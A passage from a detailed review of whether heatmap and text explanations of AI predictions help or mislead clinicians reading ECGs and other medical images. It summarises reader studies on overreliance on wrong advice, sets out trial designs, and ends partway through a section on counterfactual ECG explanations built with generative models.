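| Own diagnosis first | Unaided | 45% | 66% |
| Own diagnosis first | After the advice | 63% | 68% |
| Own diagnosis first | After the explanation | 67% | 69% |
| Advice first | With the advice | 83% | 82% |
| Advice first | After the explanation | 82% | 82% |

The explanations made little difference. The largest gain, among novices, was 4 percentage points, or one ECG in 25. If explanations did nothing, an overall difference at least as large as the one observed would arise about 8% of the time (p = 0.081), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. However, 44 readers are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

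Even the 4-point gain may not come from the explanations. Readers always saw the explanation after they had diagnosed the same ECG with the advice, and no group reconsidered its diagnosis without an explanation. Some readers may have changed their answers just because they had another chance to think. The design could also have hidden a benefit, since people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

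The timing of the advice mattered far more (p < 0.001). Readers who saw it before giving their own diagnosis were much more accurate than those who saw it afterwards. Cabitza and colleagues, who had expected early advice to bias readers, suggest that readers who have already given a diagnosis tend to defend it, while early advice replaces their gut feeling and leaves more room for careful reasoning.

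The advice-first readers rejected some of the wrong advice. They diagnosed an average of 16.4 of the 20 ECGs correctly (82%), but the advice was right for only 14. The average reader must therefore have reached the right diagnosis in at least 2.4 of the six cases with wrong advice.

This calculation assumes that everyone answered all 20 cases, which may not be true. The researchers collected 1,352 responses, but if everyone had finished, there would have been 21 × 20 × 3 + 23 × 20 × 2 = 2,180 diagnoses. The advice for the first five ECGs was always right, because the researchers did not want to create distrust at the start. Anyone who stopped early therefore received advice that was right more than 70% of the time. If people stopped early more often in the advice-first group, that group's advantage would be smaller than it looks.

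### More persuasive, whether right or wrong

A small change in accuracy can hide larger changes in opposite directions, so Cabitza and colleagues also examined how readers responded to right and wrong advice. Two of their measures matter most here:

- *Accepting a correction*: of the cases where the reader was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the final diagnosis was right.
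- *Resisting an error*: of the cases where the reader was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the final diagnosis was still right.

The explanations made readers who gave their own diagnosis first significantly more willing to follow the adviser, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Following wrong advice more readily is called overreliance, or automation bias.

An explanation could make a clinician worse at catching the network's errors without changing the clinician's overall accuracy. Suppose it persuades a clinician reading 20 ECGs to accept one more of the network's correct diagnoses and one more of its wrong ones. The clinician avoids one mistake but misreads an ECG they would otherwise have read correctly, so their accuracy stays the same.

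The size of this effect is uncertain. Cabitza and colleagues plot the two shares but don't give the figures in the text. With 21 readers and six wrong suggestions, the second share is based on at most 126 readings, and it counts only those in which the reader started with the right diagnosis. The explanation stage also gave readers another chance to accept the adviser's suggestion, and some might have done so without any explanation.

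The researchers also estimate that the advice changed about three diagnoses in 20, and that just under half of these changes led to a mistake. That would leave almost no net benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the 18-point gain among novices.

Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for cases in which explanations meant to make a black box transparent have no effect or make decisions worse. The second experiment in their paper, on knee scans, did use real Grad-CAM maps. Less experienced radiologists who diagnosed first were right 73% of the time with the maps and 84% without them, but only 12 radiologists took part and no difference between the individual conditions was significant.

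### High marks for wrong explanations

To catch an error from its explanation, a doctor has to notice that the explanation is bad. *Painting the black box white*, a companion paper on the same experiment, reports how the readers rated each written explanation for comprehensibility, appropriateness and utility. The researchers told them that "appropriateness" included whether the explanation was plausible and correct. On the average of the three ratings, wrong explanations scored almost as high as right ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.791).

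None of the five simple ECGs had a wrong explanation, but four of the nine medium ECGs and four of the six difficult ones did. Readers may have missed the flaws because they could not interpret the difficult ECGs themselves, and might have spotted similar flaws in easy ones. That would still be a problem in practice, since doctors need the most help with difficult ECGs.

Readers' average ratings of the explanations correlated strongly with their trust in AI at the end of the experiment (0.71) but only weakly with their trust at the beginning (0.27). The paper concludes that explanations influence trust, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the advice. A reader who came to like the adviser for its diagnoses might also have rated its explanations generously. If explanations do raise trust, wrong ones would have raised these readers' trust about as much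 as right ones.

Trust rose significantly among novices, who were right in 45% of cases on their own and so had good reason to trust advice that was right in 70%. Among experts, who were right in 66% of cases on their own, the increase was not significant.

The readers distinguished good advice from bad somewhat better in their decisions than in their ratings. After reading an explanation, they changed their diagnosis significantly more often when the adviser's diagnosis was right than when it was wrong. Whether the explanation was correct made no significant difference. They may have rechecked the ECG and found that the adviser's diagnosis fitted it, in which case rechecking protected them from wrong advice more than the quality of the explanation did.

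These results might not apply to heatmaps. A sentence about absent P waves names the sign to check, while a heatmap only colours an area and may be unable to mark a wave that is not there. Readers might find heatmaps less persuasive, or their errors harder to recognise. The experiment also involved no network, so it cannot show whether an accurate account of a network's reasoning would help.

### Pointing to the right place

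*Tell Me or Show Me?* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a heatmap. In this study, 23 physicians at a German university hospital diagnosed nine ECGs each while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Three ECGs were plain, three had coloured markings on the segments relevant to the diagnosis, and three came with a written diagnosis. Although the researchers prepared the markings by hand and ensured both kinds of support were always correct, they told the physicians that a very good but imperfect algorithm had produced them.

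| | Plain ECG | Marked ECG | ECG with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Viewing time on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

The markings clearly changed where the physicians looked, but the 10-point gain in accuracy was not significant. With three ECGs per condition, it amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every three physicians. Physicians who looked longer at the relevant segments also did not diagnose the ECGs more accurately.

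The study tested a best case for heatmaps in one respect, because real heatmaps often highlight the wrong place. Many physicians found the markings distracting and hard to ignore, and some felt biased towards the marked segments. A misplaced highlight might therefore draw a doctor's attention away from the abnormality, but the study did not test this.

Unlike AI-ECG products, the study also did not show markings and a diagnosis together. Physicians who saw only the correct diagnosis gave a different answer in about a fifth of cases. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some rejected the diagnosis because they could not find the evidence for it on the ECG. Markings might help those physicians accept correct advice, but they could also make wrong advice more convincing.

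### Hints that did not seem to mislead

A small study of a real model gives a result that seems more reassuring. In *Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment*, Tang, Pham and colleagues (2025) built a system that compares an ECG with written observations for and against a diagnosis, such as a PR interval above or below 200 milliseconds. They showed two physicians 48 ECGs with these observations, but without the system's final score, and asked whether a particular rhythm was present. The physicians were right in 86.2% of the cases the system got right and 87.3% of the cases it got wrong.

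The physicians may have ignored the observations, since a physician can check the ECG for atrial fibrillation, atrial flutter, fast sinus rhythm and paced rhythm. The two physicians did better with the system than the system did alone (86.5% against 71.6%), but they might have reached 86.5% without it. Tang and colleagues did not measure how well the physicians did unaided.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The set contained 24 ECGs with the rhythm in question and 24 without it, so accuracy should equal the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the physicians, Tang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 86.5% and a specificity of 58.7%, which average 72.6%, but the reported accuracy is 86.5%. They may have calculated sensitivity in an unusual way. The physicians' specificity was lower when the system was wrong (47.8%) than when it was right (61.6%), which could mean that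 wrong hints led them to report rhythms that were absent.

### Two planned trials of heatmaps

Only very small experiments, such as the one by Neves and colleagues with three readers, have measured how real heatmaps affect ECG diagnoses.

Lucic and colleagues designed a much larger test for a Brazilian telemedicine company. They had already interviewed its staff about its network for flagging unreadable ECGs. The plan, published in 2022 as work in progress, is to compare three conditions in six clinics: no AI, the network's prediction alone, and the prediction with a Grad-CAM map. Each clinic works under two of the conditions and switches halfway. For each flagged recording, technicians log whether they agree with the network and whether they repeat the ECG. Physicians later judge the quality of the recordings, so the researchers can count both needless repeats and poor recordings that nobody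 repeated.

The network's performance limits how much a heatmap could help. About 75 in every 1,000 of the company's recordings (7.5%) are unreadable. The network would flag about 32 of these, along with about 15 good recordings. A heatmap might help technicians recognise the 15 false alarms, or show them what to fix in the 32 poor recordings. It could not help with the 43 unreadable recordings the network misses, because technicians would get no warning about them.

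The trial would measure real work over time, which no reader study does, but its central comparison is small. Each of the six clinics would try one of three possible pairs of conditions, so only two clinics would try both the prediction alone and the prediction with a map. An unusually careful technician at one of them could strongly affect the result.

The other trial, which Bauer (2025) registered as *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, is a randomised experiment on diagnosis with about 130 physicians and medical students. Participants first decide without help whether ECGs show a heart attack. In a second round, one group sees the network's predicted probability, and the other sees the probability with Grad-CAM highlights. Because the groups differ only in the highlights, practice and the advice itself should affect both equally. This solves the main problem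 with Cabitza and colleagues' design.

Bauer planned to finish collecting data on 10 December 2025. The registry entry contains no results, and none appear to have been published by early December 2026.

Bauer will measure two main outcomes in the trial, diagnostic accuracy and alignment. Alignment is the gap between the participant's estimate of the probability of a heart attack and the network's. A smaller gap is an improvement only when the network is right. If the network gives a healthy patient a probability of 90%, a physician whose estimate moves from 30% to 80% after seeing the highlights narrows the gap from 60 points to 10, but moves towards a wrong diagnosis.

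Bauer will also check whether participants choose the leads that the Grad-CAM maps highlight. This makes sense only if the maps differ between leads, and Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary one-dimensional network do not.

### What a decisive experiment would need

Bhardwaj and colleagues say the effect of ECG heatmaps on clinical decisions is largely unexplored. They call for randomised reader studies that compare AI predictions alone with predictions plus explanations. These studies would measure clinicians' accuracy, how well their confidence matches it, and how often they overrule the AI when it is wrong.

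Studies need to compare predictions plus heatmaps with predictions alone, because predictions have large effects even without an explanation. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* compared AI-assisted readings with physicians' readings for heart attacks with ST elevation. The AI-assisted readings detected 96.7% of them, against 68.3% for the physicians, but correctly cleared only 75.9% of the other ECGs, against 84.5%. If a study compared predictions plus heatmaps only with unaided readings, its readers could mistakenly attribute such a gain in detection to the heatmaps. A heatmap would be useful if it helped doctors dismiss the extra false alarms without dismissing real heart attacks.

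Researchers also need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. If e is the share of wrong advice, then

overall accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy with right advice + e × accuracy with wrong advice.

Suppose heatmaps raise accuracy by 5 points when the network is right and lower it by 10 points when it is wrong. With 30% wrong advice, as in Cabitza and colleagues' experiment, overall accuracy rises by 0.5 points and the maps seem to do almost nothing. With 5% wrong advice, it rises by 4.25 points and they seem useful. With 50%, it falls by 2.5 points and they seem harmful. The overall result changes with the share of wrong advice, even though clinicians respond to the maps in the same way. Studies outside ECG reading already report the effects of right and wrong advice separately, among them *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

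To measure how accurate readers are when the advice is wrong, a study needs enough cases with wrong advice. With six, as in the ECG study, one answer changes a reader's score by 17 percentage points. If readers resist each wrong suggestion about half the time, a trial with six such cases and 50 readers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points between groups. With 30 such cases, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Both estimates are optimistic because they ignore differences in skill between readers. Recruiting more readers would not fully make up for having few cases, because they would all see the same six errors, which might be unusually easy or hard to spot. A mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* included more, with 12 wrong suggestions among 40 cases.

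The easiest way to get more wrong predictions is to make the network err more often, but this could make readers more suspicious than they would be of a good network. At a realistic error rate of 5%, a study would need 600 ECGs to get 30 wrong predictions. Large sets are feasible, at least with few readers. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six cardiologists read 403 ECGs for heart muscle disease, first alone and then with a network's probability score and diagnosis. The network was right 82.9% of the time, so each cardiologist saw about 69 wrong predictions. The researchers could have added a heatmap to a randomly chosen half of the ECGs in the second reading.

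The maps and the errors should both come from the network whose predictions the clinicians see. If researchers invent an error and draw a map to match, they decide in advance how suspicious the map looks. The experiment also has to find out whether maps of real errors look different from maps of correct predictions.

A third group could see the same predictions with maps from an untrained copy of the network. If these maps changed diagnoses as much as the real ones, the effect would come from seeing any coloured picture, not from what the network had learned. This group would also help test Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz's view that clinicians mostly treat saliency maps as reassurance and rarely change a patient's management because of them. If the untrained network's maps reassured clinicians just as much, the reassurance would be unfounded.

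## Do explanations make clinicians trust wrong predictions?

Cabitza and colleagues' ECG experiment suggested that explanations can make readers more willing to follow wrong advice, but it included only six wrong suggestions. Larger experiments with X-rays, skin photographs and prescription questions give clearer evidence. In these, text explanations often made people more willing to accept wrong advice, while heatmaps mostly made little difference.

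### Heatmaps that should have looked wrong

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians recognize a biased model. They gave 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause. They assessed two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the clinicians,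 chosen at random, saw heatmaps along with the predictions.

Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Each clinician made nine judgements with a biased model (three diagnoses for each of three patients), so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

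The heatmaps reduced the loss by about 2 points, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have prevented more than half of the loss or none of it. The heatmaps did not reliably stop clinicians from relying on the biased model, but the experiment does not show that they increased that reliance.

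This is discouraging because the researchers had meant the bias to be easy to spot. The maps highlighted bones, whose density indicates a patient's age, instead of the lungs. A network that used age as a shortcut on an ECG might highlight the P wave, where a doctor would also look for signs of atrial fibrillation. Clinicians who overlook a highlighted collarbone are unlikely to find a highlighted P wave suspicious.

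The comparison is limited because the clinicians took an online survey, their median age was 34, and some may not have understood what the heatmap colours meant. Cardiologists who had learned to read heatmaps might do better.

### Text misled people more than heatmaps did

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared heatmap and text explanations with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays, and for each one an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. They came with no explanation for 20 X-rays, a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, a short text in the style of a radiology report for 20, and both for 20. The participants believed they were using four different models, but the same classifier made all the predictions.

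Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Yet they liked text best and ranked heatmaps last, below no explanation. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. This lower opinion may have made them more careful when they saw heatmaps.

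Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. A highly rated explanation could still misrepresent how the network reached its prediction, and it could describe real features of the image yet support a wrong diagnosis. Explanations tended to help when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice with a poor one. For the opposite pairings, participants with heatmaps were 4.9 points less accurate than participants without any explanation.

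Such mismatches could easily occur with ECGs. If a network misclassified ST elevation from another cause as a heart attack, the heatmap would highlight a real abnormality in support of a wrong answer. Dobiczek and colleagues' maps matched experts' marks at least as closely when the network was wrong as when it was right. Grad-CAM also gives a reader less to judge by on most ECGs than on an X-ray, because it can mark a region of the lung but cannot single out a lead on most ECGs.

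A larger study of skin diagnosis, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, also found a much stronger effect for text. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the preprint of that study, asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. A large language model wrote the text explanations. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to or took from people's accuracy:

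| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| The same with a Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| The same with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| The same with text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Seeing the AI's prediction accounted for most of the gain from correct predictions and most of the loss from incorrect ones. Adding a heatmap changed the result by less than 1 point in either case, while adding text raised it by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong.

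Specialists gained little from heatmaps either. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

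Explanations based on feature importance may be riskier in other forms. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians choosing antidepressants had an average accuracy of 0.357 without advice and 0.262 with wrong advice and a feature-based explanation. The wrong advice alone could have caused part of that drop, so the comparison does not isolate the explanation's effect.

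### Fifteen prescription questions

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, provide the clearest estimate of the effect of adding a written explanation to right and wrong advice. The participants were 257 medical students answering exam questions about prescribing, although the paper calls them physicians and their decisions diagnostic. For each question, the students read a written description of a patient, with no ECGs or other images, and chose the best of five drugs.

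The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then revised their answers. About half the students also saw GPT-4o's reasoning. The researchers measured accuracy as the share that a student finally gave to the right drug:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Advice and explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
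| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

Students who received wrong advice had very low accuracy, even when the advice came without an explanation. On their own, they had answered 61.7% of similar questions correctly. Some of the difference may be because the questions GPT-4o got wrong were also harder for students, but much of it probably came from the advice.

The estimate of harm, a loss of 4.9 points, may come from only four questions. The group without explanations made 1,419 decisions with right advice and 516 with wrong advice, and the group with explanations made 1,408 and 512. That is exactly 11 and 4 per student, which suggests that everyone answered the same 15 questions. If so, a different four questions with wrong advice could have given a noticeably different result. The paper's standard errors account for differences between students but not between questions.

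These figures do not transfer directly to ECG heatmaps, because a heatmap contains no argument. They are more relevant to written explanations of an ECG reading, such as Khalid and colleagues' short reports.

### Why would a wrong explanation persuade?

Khanna and colleagues propose that an explanation adds weight to the advice whether or not the advice is right. For the recommended drug and any one of the others, their model amounts to

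odds after the advice = odds before × (0.73 / 0.0675) × w.

The AI recommends the right drug with probability 0.73. The model divides the remaining 0.27 equally among the four wrong drugs, 0.0675 each. The factor w is the extra weight the explanation adds. It is 1 without an explanation and exp(λq) with one, where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations persuade the reader.

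Suppose a student gives drug A a 60% chance of being right and drugs B, C, D and E 10% each. The AI recommends B. Without an explanation, the student should now give B 55% and A 30%. If an explanation doubles the weight of the advice (w = 2), B rises to 71% and A falls to 19%. The explanation therefore raises the probability the student gives the right answer by 16 points if B is right, and lowers it by 11 points if A is right.

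The real students showed a similar pattern. Explanations of correct advice raised accuracy by 13.9 points among students whose first answer was wrong, while explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3% among those whose first answer was right.

The model assumes that, on average, explanations of right and wrong advice seem equally good. This is plausible for a language model, which can write a fluent argument for either drug. If explanations of wrong advice seemed worse, w would be smaller for them, and readers could use the difference to catch errors. The experiment tested consequences of this assumption but did not test it directly. One consequence was misplaced confidence. On a scale from 0.2 to 1, explanations raised students' confidence by 0.032 when the AI was right and by 0.046 when it was wrong.

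*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. These increases would be beneficial only if they occurred mainly when the system was right.

In Kayser and colleagues' X-ray study, explanations generally contained much less correct information when the prediction was wrong, and participants seemed to make better use of this difference with heatmaps than with text. Xu and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that fluent text comes already interpreted, while viewers have to interpret a heatmap themselves. ECG heatmaps may not differ reliably between right and wrong predictions, since Bender and colleagues found heatmaps that highlighted noise for both.

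### When do the losses outweigh the gains?

If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the net effect of Khanna and colleagues' explanations is

p × 6.3 − (1 − p) × 4.9.

The net effect in the experiment was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points. It would be zero at p = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) ≈ 0.44, so if the two effects stayed fixed, the explanations would lower accuracy overall when the AI was right less than about 44% of the time.

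They might change, because people could learn to distrust a system that is usually wrong. The threshold is also imprecise. It ranges from 19%, using the most favourable ends of the paper's two confidence intervals, to 62%, using the least favourable ends.

Whether an AI-ECG model exceeds these thresholds depends on its accuracy in the cases where it shows an explanation, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose a network screens 1,000 people for a weak left ventricle, and 30 of them have one. It detects 27 of the 30 and wrongly flags 97 of the other 970. The network is correct for 900 of the 1,000 people (90%) but for only 27 of the 124 it flags (22%). If explanations appeared only with these flags and had the effects that Khanna and colleagues measured, they would lower doctors' accuracy on flagged patients by about 2.5 percentage points.

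The threshold depends on the ratio of loss to gain, not on their size. For the lay people in the skin study, Grad-CAM gained 0.9 points and lost 0.7 compared with the prediction alone, so the threshold is again 44%, though differences that small could easily be due to chance. Text explanations gained 4.8 points and lost 6.5, so their threshold is 58%.

The calculation also counts all mistakes as equally serious. In an emergency department, an explanation that helped doctors accept correct warnings of heart attacks might be worth having even if it led to more false alarms and lowered overall accuracy.

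### Does expertise protect against wrong explanations?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in each photograph. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

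The physicians' accuracy may also have been too low for wrong advice to reduce it much. Without help, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw about 2.5 cases with wrong advice. If they would have been right on about 11.5% of those on their own, the AI could have changed only about 44 right answers across all 153 physicians. Cardiologists reading ECGs would usually have far more right answers to begin with.

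A group of 320 medical students did the same task, and the researchers classed more of them as deferential. They counted people as deferential if they were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong, so even someone who ignored the advice and made a different mistake would count.

Competence did not seem to protect the students in Khanna and colleagues' study against wrong explanations. Students with above-average competence but below-average confidence gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, so explanations would harm them overall unless the AI was right at least 78% of the time. Students with low competence and high confidence gained 14.9 and lost 3.7, so the AI would need to be right only 20% of the time for explanations not to harm them overall. These comparisons were exploratory, and the test of whether competence increased the harm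 from wrong advice was not significant.

The two studies may be less contradictory than they look. Competent but unsure students often start with the right answer, so a persuasive wrong explanation can make them much less accurate. A cardiology resident who correctly suspects a harmless cause of ST elevation but lacks confidence could be misled in the same way.

People with the same training can also respond differently to explanations. Nicolson and colleagues (2025) asked sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations that compared the scan with stored examples reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them.

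The average effect was larger in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Still, 20 did worse with explanations, 34 did better and 22 did the same. Some of this variation is probably chance, since a few lucky or unlucky answers can change one person's score. Researchers would have to test the same people again on new cases to find out whether explanations consistently mislead some clinicians.

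### Timing and format

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. When text explanations came first, the share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 points higher. However, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy for physicians or lay people, and the ECG readers in Cabitza and colleagues' experiment did better when the advice came first. Early advice probably helps when the AI is much better than the reader, while an independent diagnosis gives the reader something to compare with the advice when the AI is wrong. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a compromise in which the user gives a diagnosis first and the AI then points out other conditions to consider.

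Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single AI recommendation and others two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and 6.6 with probabilities. The researchers conclude that probabilities make the harm worse, but the difference between the two drops is small enough to be chance. Among students who saw explanations, those shown probabilities were also more accurate when the AI was wrong (11.6%) than those shown a single recommendation (7.3%), and their accuracy fell further because it was higher without explanations.

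The same paper also proposes showing explanations only when the AI is confident. This would help little if the AI's confidence were a poor guide to whether it is right. GPT-4o's more confident advice was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for all its advice. Developers of an ECG network would need to check that its probabilities separate right predictions from wrong ones much better than GPT-4o's confidence did.

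The content of an explanation may matter more than its timing. Spitzer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists diagnose cases with no help or with one of three kinds of output from a large language model: a diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2% compared with no help and by 7.2% compared with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

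The opposite happened to the medical students, although both groups read a language model's reasoning. Radiologists can check many of the steps against the image and reject the diagnosis if the text describes a mass that is not there. Students who do not know which drug is better have less to check the argument against.

An ECG heatmap contains no statement that a doctor could check, but added text could supply one, such as a QRS duration. In Kayser and colleagues' study, heatmaps with text worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation.

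A doctor who checks the statements in an AI's explanation can still be misled if they are true but the AI's conclusion is wrong. In the X-ray study, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI's wrong conclusion when its text explanation contained mostly correct information than when they saw no explanation.

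## Can an altered ECG explain a prediction better than a heatmap?

A heatmap can mark the PR interval, but it cannot show whether a longer or a shorter interval would raise the network's score. Arends and colleagues propose six levels of explanation for ECG networks, and heatmaps reach only the second lowest:

| Level | What the explanation provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond the prediction | Atrial fibrillation: 97% |
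| 1 | A location | A heatmap over the P wave in V1 |
| 2 | The effect of a change | Shortening the PR interval raises the network's confidence in sinus rhythm |
| 3 | A named feature | ST elevation in V2 |
| 4 | A reason why the feature supports the diagnosis | ST elevation in the lower leads with reciprocal changes suggests a heart attack |
| 5 | Expert reasoning | The ECG finding combined with the patient's history, the literature and the likely course |

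Counterfactual ECGs belong at level 2, because they show a change that alters the prediction. Arends and colleagues think they could help reach level 3 too, because a cardiologist can often put a name to the change. (They say the same of networks that compare an ECG with stored examples.)

The levels rank explanations by how much they contain, not by how faithful they are. A language model could write a level 5 explanation for a prediction that another network made for different reasons. Arends and colleagues also tested only heatmaps, so their results do not show that altered ECGs are more faithful.

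### Finding the nearest ECG with a different answer

*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) defines a counterfactual as a synthetic input for which the model gives a desired output that differs from its output for the original. It should also stay close to the original, so that the new output can be traced to a few specific changes. A program therefore looks for the ECG x′ that minimises

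loss( S(x′), target ) + λ × d(x, x′),

where S is the network's output, the target is the answer the developer wants to see, and d is the distance between the altered ECG and the patient's ECG x. The loss is large while the output is still far from the target. The weight λ sets the price of each change.

First-degree atrioventricular block, which doctors define as a PR interval above 200 milliseconds, makes a simple example. Imagine a network whose probability for this diagnosis depends only on the PR interval in milliseconds:

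p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(PR − 200)/10)).

A patient with a PR interval of 240 milliseconds gets a probability of 98%. The target is "no block", the loss is −ln(1 − p), and the distance is the square of the shortening, counted in steps of 10 milliseconds. The best altered ECG then depends on λ:

| λ | Shortening | New PR interval | New probability of block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22 ms | 218 ms | 86% |
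| 0.05 | 43 ms | 197 ms | 43% |
| 0.01 | 60 ms | 180 ms | 12% |

At λ = 0.2, the penalty for changing the ECG is too large and the prediction does not flip. At λ = 0.05, it flips when the PR interval falls just below the textbook limit. On the tracing, the doctor would see the P wave move closer to the QRS complex while everything else stayed the same. If the prediction had flipped only at 170 milliseconds, the doctor would have learned that the network's limit was wrong, which a heatmap of the PR interval could not have shown.

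Altered ECGs can also show how a network combines signs. Integrated gradients gave identical heatmaps for two imaginary networks, one that multiplied ST elevation by reciprocal depression and one that added half the elevation to the depression. The altered ECGs would differ, because a program could bring the first network's score to zero by removing just the depression but would have to remove both signs for the second.

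### Why the search needs a generator

The example allowed only one kind of change. A program that can change all 60,000 voltages of a recording separately will usually alter the prediction by adding noise, because that takes a smaller change.

Suppose a network gives an ECG of 60,000 voltages a raw score of −3, equivalent to a probability of 5%, and that adding 1 millivolt to any single voltage would move the score up or down by 0.02. Shifting every voltage by 0.005 millivolts in whichever direction raises the score adds 60,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 6, which brings the score to +3 and the probability to 95%. On ECG paper each shift is 0.05 millimetres, too small to see. A real sign, such as an ST segment raised by 0.1 millivolts for 100 milliseconds in two leads and ten beats, changes 1,000 voltages and adds at most 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2. Its squared distance from the original ECG is 1,000 ×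 0.1² = 10, compared with 60,000 × 0.005² = 1.5 for the invisible shifts. The invisible shifts therefore change the score at least three times as much as the real sign, even though by this measure they leave the ECG much closer to the original.

Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. They reveal a weakness in the network, but a doctor comparing the two tracings would see no difference.

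Measuring the distance between the original and altered ECGs voltage by voltage causes a second problem. Moving a P wave clear of its old position means flattening the trace in one place and drawing a wave in another, which counts as twice as much change as erasing the wave. A program seeking the smallest change might therefore remove first-degree block by deleting the P wave, which replaces one abnormality with another.

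Most ECG researchers deal with the noise problem by searching among the outputs of a generative model, which has learned from many recordings what ECGs look like. A variational autoencoder, for example, has an encoder that compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers z, called the latent code, and a decoder D that rebuilds the heartbeat from it. Training also arranges the codes smoothly, so a small change to a code usually produces a similar, realistic heartbeat. The program searches for a new code z′ and shows the doctor D(z′). The search can't produce scattered noise because the decoder has no code for it. Van Steenkiste, Deschrijver and Dhaene (2019), in *Generating an Explainable ECG Beat Space With Variational Auto-Encoders*, used such codes to find representative beat patterns.

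### Turning a diagnosis up and down

Vessies, Vadgama and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable ECG classification via a query-based latent space traversal (qLST)*, trained an autoencoder on 864,051 median beats from Utrecht and used it to explain three networks that recognised 28 ECG labels. Instead of running a new search for each patient, they trained a small extra network to make the step. It receives the patient's code z and a desired probability q, and outputs a change Δz. Its training minimises

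cross-entropy( q, S(D(z + Δz)) ) + α × mean squared difference between D(z + Δz) and D(z),

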